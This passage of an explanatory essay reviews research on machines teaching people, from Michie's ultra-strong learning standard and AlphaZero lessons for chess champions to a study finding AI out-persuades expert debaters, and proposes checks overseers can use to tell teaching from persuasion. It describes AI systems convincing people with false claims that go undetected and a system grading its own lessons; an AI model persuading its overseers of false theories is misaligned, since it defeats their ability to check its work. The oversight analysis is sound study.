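In 1988, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie proposed a standard for machines that teach. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes its three levels. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches those rules to people, who then perform better than people who studied only the data.

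To measure how much a machine's explanation helps, researchers divide similar people into two groups. One group learns alone from examples, the other gets the explanation, and both are tested on new problems. The effect is the second group's average score minus the first's. This tests understanding better than asking people whether the explanation was clear, because they have to apply it to cases they have not seen.

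Muggleton and colleagues tested how well people understood rules about relations, such as family relationships. One sample question uses a relation p1, which holds when one person is another's father or mother, and a relation p, which links two people through two p1 steps. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, the correct answer is that p holds between John and Harry, and a reader may realise that p means "grandparent". People's understanding depended on how complex the rules were and whether they contained nameless relations like p1, which resemble new scientific concepts in starting out without a familiar name.

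In the main experiment, participants could not learn a relation from examples alone but applied it correctly once they had the machine's definition. Some concepts are therefore hard for people to discover but easy to understand once defined, which is encouraging for overseers.

A machine's explanation can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a game equivalent to noughts and crosses. A useful rule is to make two pairs at once, each one square short of a win, while the opponent has none, because the opponent can block only one. Counting pairs is quicker than searching through every possible sequence of moves. People given the machine's rules did significantly better than those who learned alone when the rules were short and easy to carry out, and significantly worse when they were not.

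Explanations written by language models have had less success. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people to find a fault in a circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the possible faults in half. With eight equally likely faults, a test that separates four from four gives one bit of information, while one that separates one from seven gives only about 0.54. The analysis included 144 people, who learned alone, with explanations from language models, or with short explanations by experts. They then chose tests to find faults in circuits, blockages in water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

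Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference overall in any of the three areas. In a later analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the experts' explanations helped with circuits and the language models' did not. Yet three language models, two of which had also written explanations, had rated explanations made by the same method above handmade ones that had helped people in earlier studies. Developers of a translation layer should therefore measure what people learn from it, because an AI judge may prefer explanations that people do not learn from.

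A false theory can meet Michie's standard. Someone who had learned Ptolemy's system, in which the sun goes round the earth, would predict next year's position of Mars better than someone who had spent the same time studying a table of past positions. The result also depends on who decides which answers are correct. In the circuit study, researchers could calculate the best test. But if a system marks the answers to its own lessons, its pupils can score well by copying its mistakes.

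### Chess champions as pupils

The best evidence that experts can learn new concepts from a machine comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. They searched for patterns in its internal activity that were stronger along the sequence of moves it chose than along worse ones it had considered, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

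They then kept a pattern only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and it matched AlphaZero's own games better than games between human grandmasters. Fewer than 2 per cent of the patterns passed both tests.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's calculated continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

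| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and only then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, so White could later give up the queen and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it.

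*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a failed attempt to teach a grandmaster to value space over material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected a similar one afterwards, because the opponent could defend an extra pawn with a rook. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there. In their notes on the final puzzles, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but played a different one. Like Kuhn's foreigners, they may have followed the new idea without relying on it.

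Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It had only four participants, and seeing AlphaZero's moves may simply have encouraged them to look for stranger ones. It also had no group that practised without the lessons, so it does not meet Michie's standard. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the teacher. This is a small worry in chess because anyone can play a position out and see who wins. The players also saw only AlphaZero's moves, with no arguments for them.

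### How well AI systems persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of people. The study, first released in June 2026, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without knowing which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The elite debaters chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

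| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then imitated the AI's methods more closely, making 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

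The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Most worryingly for overseers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly with their changing their opinion.

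These were members of the public discussing policy, not scientists judging a theory in their own field. Experts would probably catch more false claims, but overseers learning a new framework would not yet be experts in it. The effects also faded among people who answered again five to ten months later, with the AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect no longer detectable. But an overseer who approved a system's work on the day of the conversation would have done so long before those later measurements.

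### Telling teaching from persuasion

If a system's lesson convinces overseers that a theory is true, that is evidence for the theory only if the system would be less likely to convince them of a false one. Suppose they initially give a theory an even chance of being true. If the system convinces them of 90 per cent of true theories and 80 per cent of false ones, the probability that the theory is true after they are convinced is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. If it convinces them of only 10 per cent of false theories, the probability is 90 per cent.

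Researchers could estimate these rates by having a system teach a correct account to some people and a plausible false account to others, on questions that specialists have settled but the learners have not studied. If both groups end up equally convinced, the system is persuading people whether or not the account is true. If learners can tell when an account is wrong, they have learned something about the subject. The results might not carry over to a new framework, where no specialist knows the answers and the system may be much better at defending its own ideas than an error it was told to teach.

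Overseers can use Poisson's method without specialists who already know the answer. Without the system's help, they derive a consequence of the theory that the system has never mentioned, and then somebody tests it. If the derivation is sound, they have understood part of the theory, and if the result matches their prediction, they also have evidence that the theory is right. If it doesn't match, the system could claim that they misunderstood the theory, as Mochizuki did of his critics. To prevent this, overseers can ask the system to confirm the derivation before anyone runs the experiment.

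Overseers can also divide the work. Some would learn the framework from the system, while others would choose the experiments and mark the answers without ever talking to it. The second group could not judge the theory's explanations, but the system could not have talked them into accepting a wrong result. The learners could protect themselves by limiting the system to short messages and checking each claim before asking for more. In the persuasion study, a similar limit removed the AI's lead over the best debaters, but the AI still changed people's minds about as much as they did.

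Overseers would have more trouble if the system taught them a new standard of explanation, as when Newton's successors stopped requiring a mechanical cause for gravity. They could show that they understood the standard by applying it to new theories, but no experiment on light or planets would settle whether they should adopt it. They could still check whether research that follows the standard makes successful predictions, though physicists took decades to build such a record for gravity.
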